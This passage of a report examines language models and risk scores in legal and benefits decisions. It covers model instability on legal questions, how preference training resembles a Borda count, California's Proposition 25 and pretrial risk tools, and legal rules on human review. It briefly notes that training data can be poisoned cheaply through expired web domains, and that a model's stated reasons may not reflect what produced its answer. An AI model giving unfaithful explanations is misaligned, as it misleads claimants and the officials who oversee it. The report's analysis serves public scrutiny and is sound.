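The researchers also compared the models with more than 1,300 Americans who answered the same problems. At its best, GPT-4 matched the majority 83% of the time, after the researchers used the people's answers to adjust the cut-off between yes and no. Answering "covered" every time would have matched the majority 61% of the time.

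An agency could word the question the same way for every claimant. That would treat claimants more uniformly, but whoever wrote the question would be choosing among possible readings of the law, much as Justin Fox did when he asked ChatGPT whether humanities grants related "at all" to DEI.

Even fixing the wording of a question may not make a model's answers consistent. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, drew 500 hard questions from real cases and asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 which side should win. The models sometimes gave a different answer when asked the same question again, although the researchers had set them to be as predictable as possible.

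Carissa Chen, who presented her results at the Harvard panel, put 100 historical questions of interpretation to 16 commercial models in more than 800,000 queries. Adding an irrelevant remark, such as that red is the best colour in the world, could change a model's answer to whether a tomato is a vegetable. She also warned that the same commercial product might give different answers a few months later. If it did, an agency relying on it would change its reading of a statute without anyone deciding to.

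### What the tests of 2026 add

Companies have since replaced most of these models, so the older figures do not describe what an official would use today. Newer tests suggest that models are still sensitive to wording. *JudgeSense* (2026) asked 25 models from six providers to judge other models' answers, using two instructions with the same meaning but different wording. Even after allowing for how often a model disagrees with itself when the wording stays the same, rewording reduced agreement on all four tasks, and on two of them the effect was large enough to matter in practice. Larger models in the same family were not reliably more stable. The tasks did not involve law, so the size of the effect may differ for statutes.

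The best recent evidence for models comes from contracts. Arbel and Hoffman (2026), in *Generative Gap Filling*, hid one negotiated term in a real contract and asked people and models to predict it from the rest. The hidden term gave them a correct answer to check predictions against, which disputes about meaning usually lack. Ordinary readers found the right term about half the time, experienced lawyers 59% of the time and the models 88%. The models' answers were consistent across different models and prompts. When the researchers changed other terms in a contract, the predictions changed in the direction the new terms implied, so the models were not simply repeating standard clauses.

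The models were almost always right when the hidden term was normal for that kind of deal, but only about 60% of the time when the parties had agreed to something unusual. Even then, they did better than any group of people tested. The lower accuracy on unusual terms is a reason for caution in applying the method to statutes, because legislatures often pass a law to depart from normal practice. Guessing what a typical statute would provide could undo that choice.

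A contract also records a bargain the parties struck. But the supporters of a statute may have agreed on a vague word because they could not agree on what it should cover, so there may be no unstated term to recover.

Fluent writing can hide a misreading of the law. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), language models took the exam for members of Poland's National Appeal Chamber. Judges on the examining committee found "cardinal errors" of legal logic in answers that resembled authentic judicial documents. One said the work "looks legitimate until you read it carefully". The most advanced models tested included GPT-4.1. Newer models may fail less often, but more polished answers also take more care to check.

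### Where a model's standard comes from

A speed limit is a rule, and a duty to drive reasonably is a standard. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) argues that reasonableness is a good test for AI because whoever applies a standard has no fixed list of conditions to follow. If a statute excuses a job seeker who had a "good reason" for missing an appointment, but nobody has defined the phrase, a model has to get its definition from outside the statute.

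One source is the model's training text. Purushothama and colleagues suggest that a model asked about meaning mostly imitates what people have written about language, such as dictionary entries and arguments in online forums, which differs from observing how people use the word. The training text also gives more influence to people who write a lot online, and they may have little in common with people who claim benefits. Chen cited work by Google researchers showing that an outsider could insert a false fact into training data by spending as little as $60 on expired web domains.

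Developers then train the model to follow instructions, which can unintentionally change how it interprets legal words. In the insurance test, the basic version of one small Llama model answered "covered" in 80 of the 138 problems, while the version trained to follow instructions answered "covered" in none of the same problems. In a larger Llama model, the same kind of training raised the number from 28 to 59. The developers presumably did not intend either change.

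Developers also use human ratings, and their instructions to the raters affect the result. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) used ratings from some people who had chosen the more helpful answer and others who had chosen the less harmful one. They tested scoring models on trick questions designed to get dangerous answers. The model trained on the helpfulness ratings scored the dangerous answer higher 52% of the time, compared with 4% for the model trained on the harmlessness ratings and 25% for the model trained on both. A company that combines the two kinds of ratings has to decide how much of each to include, and legislatures don't vote on that decision.

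### How 51 raters can lose to 49

In the usual method, raters see two answers to the same question and pick the better one. The developer uses these choices to score every answer, then trains the chatbot to produce answers that score highly. Siththaranjan and colleagues showed that pooling the choices of people who disagree can amount to a Borda count, a voting method that awards points by rank.

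Suppose 100 raters consider how a job seeker should prove a "good reason". Under answer A, the person's word is enough. Under B, any written evidence will do, and under C, the person needs an official certificate. Fifty-one raters rank the answers A, B, C, and the other 49 rank them B, C, A. A majority of 51 to 49 therefore prefers A to each alternative, so a legislature that voted on the options in pairs would choose A.

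A Borda count with two points for first place, one for second and none for third gives a different result.

| Answer | Points from 51 raters | Points from 49 raters | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: accept the person's word | 102 | 0 | 102 |
| B: any written evidence | 51 | 98 | 149 |
| C: official certificate | 0 | 49 | 49 |

B wins easily. The training method reaches the same order because it gives each answer a single score, *u*, and assumes that the scores determine how often one answer beats another:

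chance that A beats B = e^u(A) ÷ (e^u(A) + e^u(B))

No set of scores can reproduce the raters' choices exactly. The best fit gives A a score of 0, B about 0.71 and C about −0.80.

| Comparison | Raters who chose the first answer | Share the scores predict |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 51% | 33% |
| A against C | 51% | 69% |
| B against C | 100% | 82% |

The fitted scores mispredict every contest but match each answer's total number of wins. If every rater makes every comparison, B wins 49 times against A and 100 times against C, for a total of 149. The scores predict 67 and 82 wins, which also add up to 149. They therefore rank B first, although most raters prefer A to B.

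B may well be the better policy, since nobody ranks it last. But B wins only because the comparison includes C, which nobody ranks first. If the developer had asked only about A and B, A would have won by 51 to 49. Whoever chooses which answers to compare can therefore change the winner, even if everyone's opinions stay the same.

Raters can also gain by misreporting their views, as Siththaranjan and colleagues point out. If the 51 raters who like A pretended to rank B last, A would have 102 points, C 100 and B 98. They would get their first choice by falsely claiming to prefer an official certificate to ordinary written evidence.

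The result is a theorem about an idealised method that assumes unlimited ratings, pairs chosen at random with equal probability, and a scoring system flexible enough to give any answer any score. Siththaranjan and colleagues confirmed the pattern in a small test with artificial data. A real developer has limited ratings, compares some answers more often than others, and combines ratings with other training. Raters are also more likely to judge whether a reply is helpful than how to read a benefits statute. The official's question and the text of the statute also influence the answer. The theorem shows that training on human preferences need not produce the answers most people prefer, but it does not show that any government ruling has followed a Borda count.

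Following the majority would not always serve a statute's purpose either. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions and learns from its mostly well-off customers. These customers would rather read about topics other than Pell Grants, the federal aid for low-income students, so the chatbot mentions the grants less often. Well-off students gain slightly, while poor students lose information they need to pay for college. With only two options, the Borda count gives the same result as a majority vote, and neither method accounts for how much the grants matter to the minority. A legislature that creates a benefit for poor people has usually decided that their needs should count even though most voters will never claim it.

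### Would a stricter reader serve the legislature?

Language models might still follow legislation better than people do. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o a simulated appeal in a war-crimes case that 31 American federal judges had already decided in an earlier experiment. The case had four versions, in which the defendant was either sympathetic or unsympathetic and the lower court's decision either followed precedent or departed from it. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions and sympathy did not, while the judges showed the opposite pattern. Posner and Saran tried to prompt the model to decide more like a judge, but failed.

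The sample was small, with only about eight judges per version if each judge saw one. But *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, the University of Chicago Law School's account of a lecture Posner gave in April 2026, reports a similar result in another experiment. Participants decided which jurisdiction's law applied to a dispute. Human judges reached inconsistent results and sometimes made mistakes of fact or law, while the models applied the rules consistently and without error.

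That is an advantage when a legislature has written a clear rule. If Congress gives a benefit to everyone who meets six conditions, a claimant who meets all six should get it, whether or not the official likes the claimant. Engstrom's disability adjudicators show how far people can fall short of that standard.

The experiments on wording and those on judges contradict each other less than they seem to, because a model can apply a clear rule reliably and still interpret a vague word inconsistently. A legislature that wants to use a model could therefore write more precise rules, but it would have to foresee more cases and leave less to judgement.

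Posner and Saran do not think judges should imitate GPT-4o. It decided the war-crimes case much as law students had, and they doubt that students are better judges than professionals. In a passage quoted by US bankruptcy judge Cynthia Norton, they argue that people's apparent weakness is a strength, because judges can depart from a rule when following it would produce a bad outcome. But a judge who does so may be substituting personal preferences for the law. Whether departing from the rule serves the legislature depends on what the legislature authorised.

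Australia's amended job-seeker law gave officials a choice, so a system that cancelled the payment of everyone who met the formal conditions would be consistent but violate the statute. In the Dutch childcare cases, a model that followed precedent as closely as GPT-4o did might have kept upholding the all-or-nothing demands after October 2019, when the judges abandoned their earlier reading.

Posner suggests that the models are rigid because they learn from published opinions, which present each result as the product of legal rules and leave out much of what influenced the judge. A model can reproduce this "official story" without the experience behind it. He adds that the reasons a model gives may not be what produced its answer. An agency that asks a model to justify each ruling could therefore receive an explanation that cites only real law but does not show why the claimant lost.

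## California's Proposition 25: voters reject risk scores in place of bail

In November 2020 California's voters rejected a law that would have replaced cash bail with a system based on risk scores. Here the public voted on the law itself, while in the other cases legislators or ministers made the democratic decision. The California Secretary of State (2020) counted 9,358,226 votes against the law and 7,232,380 for it, or 56.4% to 43.6%. By 2026 all 58 of the state's trial courts were using risk scores anyway, and people were still paying bail.

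### What the law would have changed

People awaiting trial in California can usually leave jail by promising to return to court or by posting bail, a sum they can lose if they don't appear. Most who post bail pay an agent a nonrefundable fee of about 10% to guarantee it. At the time of the vote, bail for forgery in Los Angeles was $20,000, so the fee would have been about $2,000. People who could not raise the money generally stayed in jail.

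In 2018 the legislature passed Senate Bill 10 to abolish bail. *Proposition 25* (2020), the Legislative Analyst's Office's official analysis for voters, describes what would have replaced it. Jails would have released people arrested for most minor crimes within 12 hours, without a risk score. Staff would have assessed nearly everyone else as low, medium or high risk within 36 hours. They would generally have had to release low-risk people, and would have followed each court's own rules for medium-risk people. High-risk people would have stayed in jail until their first court hearing, where a judge would have decided whether to release them.

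The bill therefore gave the score legal force for the first day or two after an arrest. It would also have made every county adopt a scoring tool, according to KQED's *Proposition 25 Would End Cash Bail*.

The law never took effect. Opponents collected enough signatures by January 2019 to force a referendum, and California suspends a law challenged this way until voters decide on it.

### How nine facts become a recommendation

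Most California courts now use the Public Safety Assessment. According to the Laura and John Arnold Foundation's *Public Safety Assessment* (2016), researchers analysed 1.5 million cases from about 300 American jurisdictions and chose the nine factors that best predicted what defendants did after release. The tool is a very simple learned model that gives each factor a fixed number of points, and anyone can check the sums.

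Suppose police arrest a 21-year-old for stealing a car. He is already awaiting trial for shoplifting. He has one earlier conviction for a minor offence, which did not lead to jail, and he missed a court date last year. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020) gives the points for each fact.

| Fact | Missing court | New arrest | New violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
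| Aged 22 or younger | – | 2 | – |
| Charge already pending | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Earlier minor conviction | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One missed court date in two years | 2 | 1 | – |
| Total points | 4 | 7 | 2 |
| Result | 4 out of 6 | 5 out of 6 | No flag |

The pending shoplifting charge adds three points to his new-arrest total, more than a misdemeanour conviction and a felony conviction combined, although no court has found him guilty of it. If the prosecutor had dropped the charge the day before, his new-arrest score would have been 3 instead of 5.

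*How the PSA Works*, by Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research, explains that each area writes its own "release conditions matrix", a table that pairs scores with conditions such as regular check-ins. Given his scores, one county's matrix might recommend a monthly phone call and another's an electronic tag. The data can suggest how likely he is to be arrested again, but local officials make a political choice about how much risk justifies a tag when they fill in the matrix.

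Staff may not work out the scores by hand, according to Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *PSA Requirements* (2022). Software can calculate the scores, look them up in the matrix and prepare a report for the judge.

### Opponents who wanted opposite things

The bail industry brought the challenge to the law, according to the Public Policy Institute of California's *Reforming Pretrial Justice in California* (2020). The industry had collected about $560 million in fees in 2018, and the law would have ended that business.

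In *Californians Should Reject Proposition 25* (2020), Human Rights Watch also called for a No vote, but it considered money bail unjust. It objected that the tools were racially biased, that judges would have almost unlimited discretion to jail people, and that law enforcement would gain money and power. The Public Safety Assessment does not use race, but it does use pending charges and convictions. If police arrest Black people more often than white people for the same conduct, Black defendants will tend to have more points. The tool also predicts arrests rather than crimes, so its measure of success has the same weakness.

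Some civil-rights groups found both money bail and risk scores unacceptable. IVN's *California Elections 2020 Proposition 25 Replacing Money Bail* (2020) reports that the state's three ACLU affiliates opposed Senate Bill 10 in a joint statement, but that the director of the Northern California affiliate said his group would not side with bail companies to overturn it. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Pretrial Risk Assessments* argues for ending money bail without using risk scores, an option that was not on the ballot.

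Forecasts of the law's effects also differed. Human Rights Watch expected more people to be in jail before trial. The California Policy Lab's *Proposition 25's Predicted Impact in San Francisco and Sonoma Counties* (2020) predicted that more people would go free before their first hearing. Both could have been right, because judges might have detained more people at that hearing. The Legislative Analyst's Office expected fewer people in jail overall, though it warned that some people who could have paid bail would be held until trial.

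### What 56% of the vote can mean

Proposition 25 gave voters a single yes-or-no vote on two questions, whether to end bail and whether to use risk scores. The two invented electorates below each have 100 voters and produce a result close to the real one.

| Voter's view | Vote | Electorate A | Electorate B |
|---|---|---|---|
| End bail, use scores | Yes | 44 | 44 |
| End bail, no scores | No | 12 | 5 |
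| Keep bail, use scores | No | 30 | 1 |
| Keep bail, no scores | No | 14 | 50 |
| **Total voting No** | | **56** | **56** |
| **Total for ending bail** | | **56** | **49** |
| **Total for using scores** | | **74** | **45** |

In electorate A, most voters want to end bail and most accept scores, yet the law that would replace bail with scores loses. In electorate B, most voters oppose both changes. The official count cannot show which electorate California resembled. Both are also simplified, since some real voters who disliked scores presumably voted Yes because they disliked bail more.

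On the same day, Californians voted to restore voting rights to people on parole, with 58.6% in favor, and rejected tougher parole rules and sentencing, with 61.7% against. At least 2.7 million people who voted to restore those rights did not vote Yes on Proposition 25, so hostility to criminal justice reform in general does not fully explain its defeat. Some may have distrusted the risk scores, and others may have preferred bail.

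The campaign drew voters' attention to the scores. Local News Matters' *Replacing cash bail* (2020) reports that opponents warned the state was about to hand its justice system to robots. But the measure's official title mentioned only a "system based on public safety and flight risk", so a voter who read nothing else might not have known that an algorithm was involved.

### From 49 counties to 58

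Before the vote, 49 of California's 58 counties already used risk tools alongside bail, according to the Public Policy Institute of California. The Judicial Council of California, which makes policy for the state's courts, found in its *Report to the Legislature* (2026) that all 58 were using them.

| Tool | Counties in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Public Safety Assessment | 37 |
| Ohio Risk Assessment System | 10 |
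| Virginia Pretrial Risk Assessment Instrument | 10 |
| California Pretrial Assessment, revised | 1 |

Voters in 48 of these counties had rejected Proposition 25. The court in Lassen County, where 81% voted No, also uses a score. In San Luis Obispo County, 61% voted No, and six months later officials gave a presentation on the Public Safety Assessment (San Luis Obispo County Probation, *Public Safety Assessment*, 2021).

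In 2019, while the referendum was pending, the legislature set aside $75 million for a two-year pilot that included risk assessment, and the Judicial Council chose 16 court projects. Ten days after the vote, the council received recommendations on how courts should use risk assessment tools, according to the Judicial Council of California's *Pretrial Release* (2025). In the 2021 budget, the legislature extended the programme to every court, and it was soon providing $70 million a year.

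The budget's stated purpose, which does not mention scores, is to help judges impose "the least restrictive conditions" that protect the public and bring people back to court. Another statute, the California Legislature's *SB 36* (2019), regulates risk-scoring tools without requiring anyone to adopt one. The official summary in Siskiyou County's *SB36 Pretrial Compliance* refers to local governments that "elect to use" them.

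From July 2024 to June 2025, agencies produced 191,381 risk reports, not counting Los Angeles. Over the same period, 82,389 people left jail on bail, and judges released 66,762 after reviewing a risk report. Senate Bill 10 would have required risk scores and abolished bail, but California now uses both.

### Did the courts defy the voters?

The No vote rejected Senate Bill 10, but courts could still consult risk scores under the earlier law, which stayed in place. The Legislative Analyst's Office had told voters that most courts and counties already used them, and its explanation of a No vote did not suggest that this would stop.

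Since the vote, algorithms have spread with public money to the courts of at least nine more counties, which conflicts with what the vote appeared to mean. That is the opposite of what someone who voted No to keep algorithms out of the courts wanted. But anyone who voted No to keep bail got what they voted for, at least at first, and officials could not tell from the ballots which reason a voter had.

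A referendum stops a statute, so it has little effect on a practice that doesn't depend on one. Courts had chosen to use risk scores under their ordinary power to decide who goes free, and they kept that power when Senate Bill 10 fell. Opponents needed a law banning the scores to remove them. They could have proposed one as a ballot initiative, which is how Californians changed the state's privacy law on the same day. That would have required a new campaign, probably without the bail industry's help, since courts that use scores can still set bail.

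The defeat did leave county courts free to stop using risk scores, although none appears to have done so. Senate Bill 10 would have required them to keep using some tool even if they lost confidence in risk assessment.

The legislature's role is more awkward. With the money it approved in 2021, it promoted a central part of a law that voters had rejected the year before. Its budgets are democratic decisions too, and members who voted for the money could say they were funding better release decisions, without the parts of Senate Bill 10 that gave scores legal force. But asking voters about the scores separately, or at least debating a statute on them, would have made the public's view clearer than a budget item did.

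### "The judge decides"

Defenders of the tools reply that a judge may consult any lawful aid and that a score is only advice. The Laura and John Arnold Foundation, which developed one of the tools, promises in *The Public Safety Assessment (PSA)*, a leaflet on the courts' website, that "the final decision will always be made by a judge".

This answers the legal objection well, and it differs from Senate Bill 10, under which a high score would have kept someone in jail without a judge's decision. Bail schedules, the alternative to scores, are also imperfect. They set a price for each crime, which a rich defendant can pay more easily than a poor one with the same record. In Sonoma County's pilot, people spent an average of 14 hours in jail before release, compared with 71 hours for those released on bail, according to California Courts Newsroom's *Pretrial Programs Released More Defendants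 Before Trial, Decreased Rearrest Rates*. Part of that gap may be because the pilot released people with easier cases, or because people needed time to raise bail money.

The reply is weaker as an account of practice, which depends on how often judges depart from the recommendation. Thirty-five courts let judges review cases before the first hearing, some at any hour, and 19 of those send the judge the risk report automatically. A judge who reads a report at night, before the lawyers have argued the case, has less information to weigh against the score than a judge in a courtroom. Human Rights Watch would not accept the reply either, because it objected to the judges' discretion as well as to the tools.

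### What validation can establish

SB 36 requires agencies to validate their tools at least every three years and publish the results. Validation checks whether people with higher scores miss court or get arrested more often. The Judicial Council of California's *Pretrial Risk Assessment* covers four tools and uses data from October 2019 to December 2020. Most of that period fell during the pandemic, which disrupted policing and court hearings, so the results may not hold for ordinary years.

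Validation is also limited because nobody can observe whether a jailed defendant would have missed his court date if released, a problem similar to the one in the Dutch fraud inspections. If judges detain the high-scoring people who seem most dangerous and release the rest, the high-scoring group will look safer in the data than it is.

The state also knows less about most courts than about those in the pilot, because courts outside the pilot do not have to submit data on individual defendants. The Judicial Council of California's *SB 36 Pretrial Aggregated Data Report* (2023) therefore leaves them out. The council's *Bias Mitigation in Pretrial Processing* (2023) makes four general recommendations on racial disparities and leaves each pilot county to work out its own remedy. Californians might still not want a tool even if it were accurate and unbiased.

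### Bail after the vote

Judges have since narrowed the bail system that the No vote preserved. The vote rejected a statute, so it could not protect bail from constitutional limits. In 2021 the California Supreme Court held that a court may not jail people before trial solely because they cannot afford bail. In April 2026 it went further and required courts to set bail at amounts defendants can pay, according to the Daily Journal's *California cash bail system takes another hit* (2026).

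These rulings give courts a new reason to collect information about defendants. Sonoma's risk report now includes an analysis of the defendant's finances, and Fresno has added a questionnaire. *Restore $20 Million Cut from California Pretrial Services* (2026), by the Chief Probation Officers of California, cites the 2021 ruling as a reason to keep funding the programme.

The programme received $63.95 million in 2025–26, and in April 2026 the Judicial Council expected it to receive $48.95 million the following year. Courts were already planning to cut back on reviews before the first hearing and on checks of what defendants can afford. People who might have gone free after an early review would then have to post bail or wait in jail for the hearing.

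## Human review and appeal: what the laws require and what tests show

California's courts defend risk scores by pointing out that a judge makes the final decision. Data protection law in Europe and Britain similarly gives people extra rights when a computer decides alone, but not when an official takes a real part in the decision. Researchers have tested whether officials catch the computer's mistakes, with mixed results.

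### The European right to a human decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, gives people the right not to face a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly serious effects. It applies to governments as well as companies, but the exceptions are wide. A parliament may authorise automated decisions by statute, for example to award student grants, if the country also provides suitable safeguards. Daly notes in *Accountable Automated Decision-making* that many different safeguards could qualify.

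The word "solely" leaves another loophole, because one body can calculate a score and an official elsewhere can issue the ruling. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed it in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, which argued that the bank had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant could not have got an explanation from anyone, since SCHUFA denied making a decision and the bank did not know how SCHUFA had reached the score.

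The same reasoning should apply to a benefits office that nearly always follows another agency's score. It may not apply to the Dutch model used to choose which parents to inspect, because an inspection is not yet a refusal. Daly writes that courts can rarely review how an agency directs its enforcement effort.

Regulators enforce Article 22. National Law Review's *Automated Decision-Making* reports that in August 2026 a European authority fined a company whose software had blocked people from paid work on its platform for suspected fraud or low ratings. No human had assessed the cases, and 171 people had complained. The company can still appeal.

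The European Commission has proposed amending Article 22, partly to confirm that a company may automate a decision about a contract even if a human could have made it. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, reports that an early compromise among national governments appeared to drop the changes to this article. The governments agreed on their negotiating position in October 2026, but talks with the European Parliament will start only when Parliament has agreed on its own, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. The existing text applies until the two sides reach a deal.

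The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems it classes as "high-risk", including those that public authorities use to grant, reduce or reclaim essential benefits. The official overseeing such a system must be able to understand its output and to disregard or reverse it, and should watch for automation bias. People harmed by a decision can ask for an explanation of the system's role in it.

Legislators have postponed most of these requirements. The duties for benefit systems start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products start on 2 August 2028. Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* attributes the postponement to delays to technical standards, guidance and the national authorities that will enforce the rules. The right to an explanation depends on the same "high-risk" label, so it will probably be of little use before those duties start.

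The Act would also miss some of the worst cases, such as Robodebt, because its definition of AI excludes software that only carries out rules written by people.

### One benefit refusal under British law

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but replaced Article 22 on 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox describes the change in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* as a move from a general ban with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system with safeguards. The law still restricts automated decisions that use sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity. While the bill was before Parliament, the legal charity Public Law Project objected that, for all other decisions, people would lose their right not to have a computer decide alone.

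In return, Article 22C requires four safeguards. The agency must tell people about the decision and let them give their side, have a human review the decision, and contest it. *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), draft guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, gives agencies a month to respond, or three if the request is complex.

None of this applies if there was "meaningful human involvement" in taking the decision. Suppose software recommends refusing a woman's claim for housing support.

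| What the official does | How the law classes the refusal | Article 22C safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing; the software sends the letter | Solely automated | Yes |
| Reads her file, is free to award the money, but agrees with the software | Meaningful human involvement | No |
| Signs in ten seconds without opening the file | Solely automated, despite the signature | Yes, if the agency admits it |

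According to the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), an official who reviews an automated ruling should have the relevant facts, the training to understand the system and the authority to change its answer, and must step in before the ruling takes effect. Spot checks do not count as human review, because they leave some rulings unchecked. Neither does the work of the person who designed the software.

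But the agency is the first to decide which row of the table a case belongs in. In the third row, the woman would need to know that the official took ten seconds, and the agency may not tell her if it thinks the signature was enough. Organisations do make this mistake. The regulator spoke with 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026, and Chambers and Partners quotes its finding that many were probably relying on solely automated decisions to recruit staff without realising it. Benefits offices may be more careful, since they are used to appeals.

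The gap in the second row is more deliberate. The official may have read the file and still trusted a faulty score. The woman can bring an ordinary appeal under benefits law, but Article 22C does not entitle her to learn which factors led the software to recommend refusal. In the EU, she could cite the SCHUFA judgment to argue that the score was the real decision. British courts may consider that judgment but do not have to follow it.

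Article 22D of the British law, in the chapter *Rights of the data subject*, also lets ministers declare by regulation that particular kinds of case do or do not have meaningful human involvement. Both Houses of Parliament must approve the regulation but normally cannot amend it. A minister could use this power to protect claimants from officials who sign off on automated decisions without reviewing them, or to declare that a ten-second check is enough.

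A very simple system may also fall outside these rules. Under the regulator's draft, software makes no "decision" when it merely applies a rule that a human has already set, as when a shop accepts only certain payment cards. A rule that refuses benefit to anyone with savings above a fixed limit looks similar. But the regulator also lists refusing a benefit among decisions with legal effect, so it may not have intended to exempt such a rule. A statutory code that could settle the point is not expected to take effect until 2027, according to Mondaq's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*.

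An Australian court has already accepted a comparable argument. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), a taxpayer relied on a computer-generated letter that appeared to settle his debt. Most of the judges held that the tax office had made no decision, because producing the letter had not involved "a mental process of reaching a conclusion".

### What an official has to find out before signing

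The woman in the second row may have another argument, from a 1970s school dispute. Voters in Tameside, near Manchester, elected a council that wanted to keep its grammar schools. The education minister ordered the council to carry out its predecessor's plan to abolish selection. He doubted that it could select pupils in time, because teachers had threatened not to cooperate, but he had not found out whether the council could manage without them. The House of Lords, then the highest court, held that a minister must ask the right question and take reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it.

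Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, argues that this duty covers officials who rely on AI. An official who relies heavily on a recommendation should ask about the system as well as the claimant, and greater reliance calls for more inquiry. In the housing case, the official might have to find out whether anyone had tested the software on claims like hers.

This would help in the cases that Article 22C leaves out, but the threshold is high. A judge will intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought it knew enough, and the missing information must be so central that deciding without it was irrational. Showing that a further inquiry would have been sensible is not enough. The legal scholar Paul Craig doubts that this standard is strict enough for AI. Huq thinks it can work, because facts about a system's reliability become central when an official depends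 on that system.

Huq's proposal is still an argument about what the law should be. It also has a practical weakness, which Daly describes. A court usually sees only the material the official had, so if nobody told the official how often the software was wrong, the court may not see those figures either. Mackenzie-Gray Scott and Edwards would extend the government's duty of candour, its duty to give the court the relevant facts, to include an audit of the algorithm. In the American humanities case, the use of ChatGPT came out only through a court order.

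### Australia's case-by-case approach

Australia has no general right to a human decision. Its Parliament authorises computers to make decisions under particular statutes. In August 2026 it amended the law on the National Disability Insurance Scheme, which pays for disabled people's support. Weisenberger (2026), in *Robodebt encore?*, writes that the amendment lets a computer program make decisions, removes a right of appeal and will take 240,000 people off the scheme. The article's publisher strongly opposes the change, and the article acknowledges denials about automation.

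Weisenberger also objects that only 28 of 76 senators voted for the bill, with 12 against and 36 not voting. This count does not show that most senators opposed the bill, because Australian parties often pair absent members so that their votes cancel out.

If the amendment works as described, a computer using the new power would be carrying out a democratic decision rather than violating one, as Robodebt's did. That removes one ground of challenge, but the agency would still have to apply the scheme's criteria correctly and act fairly. Much depends on which decisions the power covers. A computer can add up payments from fixed rates, but whether a wheelchair or a carer's visit is "reasonable and necessary", the scheme's best-known test, depends on a person's life in ways a form may not capture. The aged-care tool has already caused a dispute about overrides for this reason.

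The government is also planning a framework for automated decisions across all its agencies. The Attorney-General's Department is leading the work, which is meant to add transparency duties and "clear safeguards", according to IDM's *Agencies Fail Transparency Test on Decision Systems*. Amendments to privacy law already require organisations to describe in their privacy policies any automated decisions that significantly affect people's rights or interests.

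In October 2025, the Australian information commissioner's office reviewed what 23 agencies with legal authority to automate decisions told the public about doing so. Only four disclosed that they automated decisions. Researchers found outside evidence that two more did, and could not tell for the remaining 17. Some of the 17 may not have automated any decisions, but a person dealing with one of them has no way of knowing. None of the 23 had published a policy on when it would use automation.

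One regulator publicly stated that it did not use AI without human oversight, yet its website calculated fees automatically. The statement could still be true, because a fee calculator need not be AI. The commissioner's office therefore recommended that agencies disclose every type of automated decision, including those made by simple calculators.

### Do officials catch the machine's mistakes?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He argued that people have not been shown to be capable of the oversight these policies depend on. In the studies he reviewed, people were poor at judging when an algorithm was wrong, and their changes to its advice often made it worse. He also thought the policies did harm by making bad systems look safe. An agency can buy a doubtful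 tool, assign an official to oversee it, and blame that official when the tool fails.

Experiments suggest that officials do not simply obey computers. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), by Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, reports three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants made a personnel decision about schoolteachers with the help of a prediction. Some were told that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. In the first two experiments, with 605 and 904 participants, people did not follow the algorithm more than the expert.

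In the second experiment, people were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype about the teacher's group, whoever gave it. An official who did the same would let through rulings that confirm a prejudice and question the others, so this kind of review would be a poor way to correct a biased system.

The third experiment, on 1,345 civil servants, did not find this pattern. It took place soon after the childcare benefits scandal, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. If so, the scandal's effect could fade. Finding no extra trust in algorithms also does not show that officials catch errors, because people can defer too readily to both algorithms and experts.

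*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger and more relevant test by the European Commission's research centre. In it, 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions. Some got recommendations from an AI system that discriminated, and others from one designed to be fair. They were equally likely to follow either, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. The fair system led to less biased choices, though people's own prejudices still affected their decisions. In interviews, participants said they put their company's interests first and wanted guidance on when to override the AI. A benefits officer with a target for clearing claims may behave much as these bankers and recruiters did.

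The best evidence from real cases comes from a court in Dane County, Wisconsin, which used the Public Safety Assessment, the risk score that most California counties have adopted. The judge received the score in roughly half of about 1,900 cases, chosen effectively at random. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, found that the score did not make the judge's decisions about cash bail more accurate, but that replacing the judge with the score or a language model would have made the decisions worse.

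In the Wisconsin study, the judge added something the score lacked, which supports keeping people in charge, but giving the judge a score did not produce the hoped-for benefit of combining the two. The result comes from one county, and a judge at a hearing has more time and independence than most benefits officers.

These studies give little reason to assume that a reviewer will find most errors. The number found depends on the task, so the studies do not support a single figure. An official can check an income figure against a payslip, but may have no similar record for checking a prediction that someone will commit fraud.

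### What happens to 500 wrong rulings

Suppose an agency issues 10,000 rulings and 500 are wrong. An official reviews every ruling and catches 30% of the errors. Of the people still left with a wrong ruling, 10% appeal, and 60% of those appeals succeed. All these rates are assumptions.

| Stage | Wrong rulings corrected | Wrong rulings left |
|---|---|---|
| Before review | – | 500 |
| Human review catches 30% | 150 | 350 |
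| 35 people appeal and 60% win | 21 | 329 |

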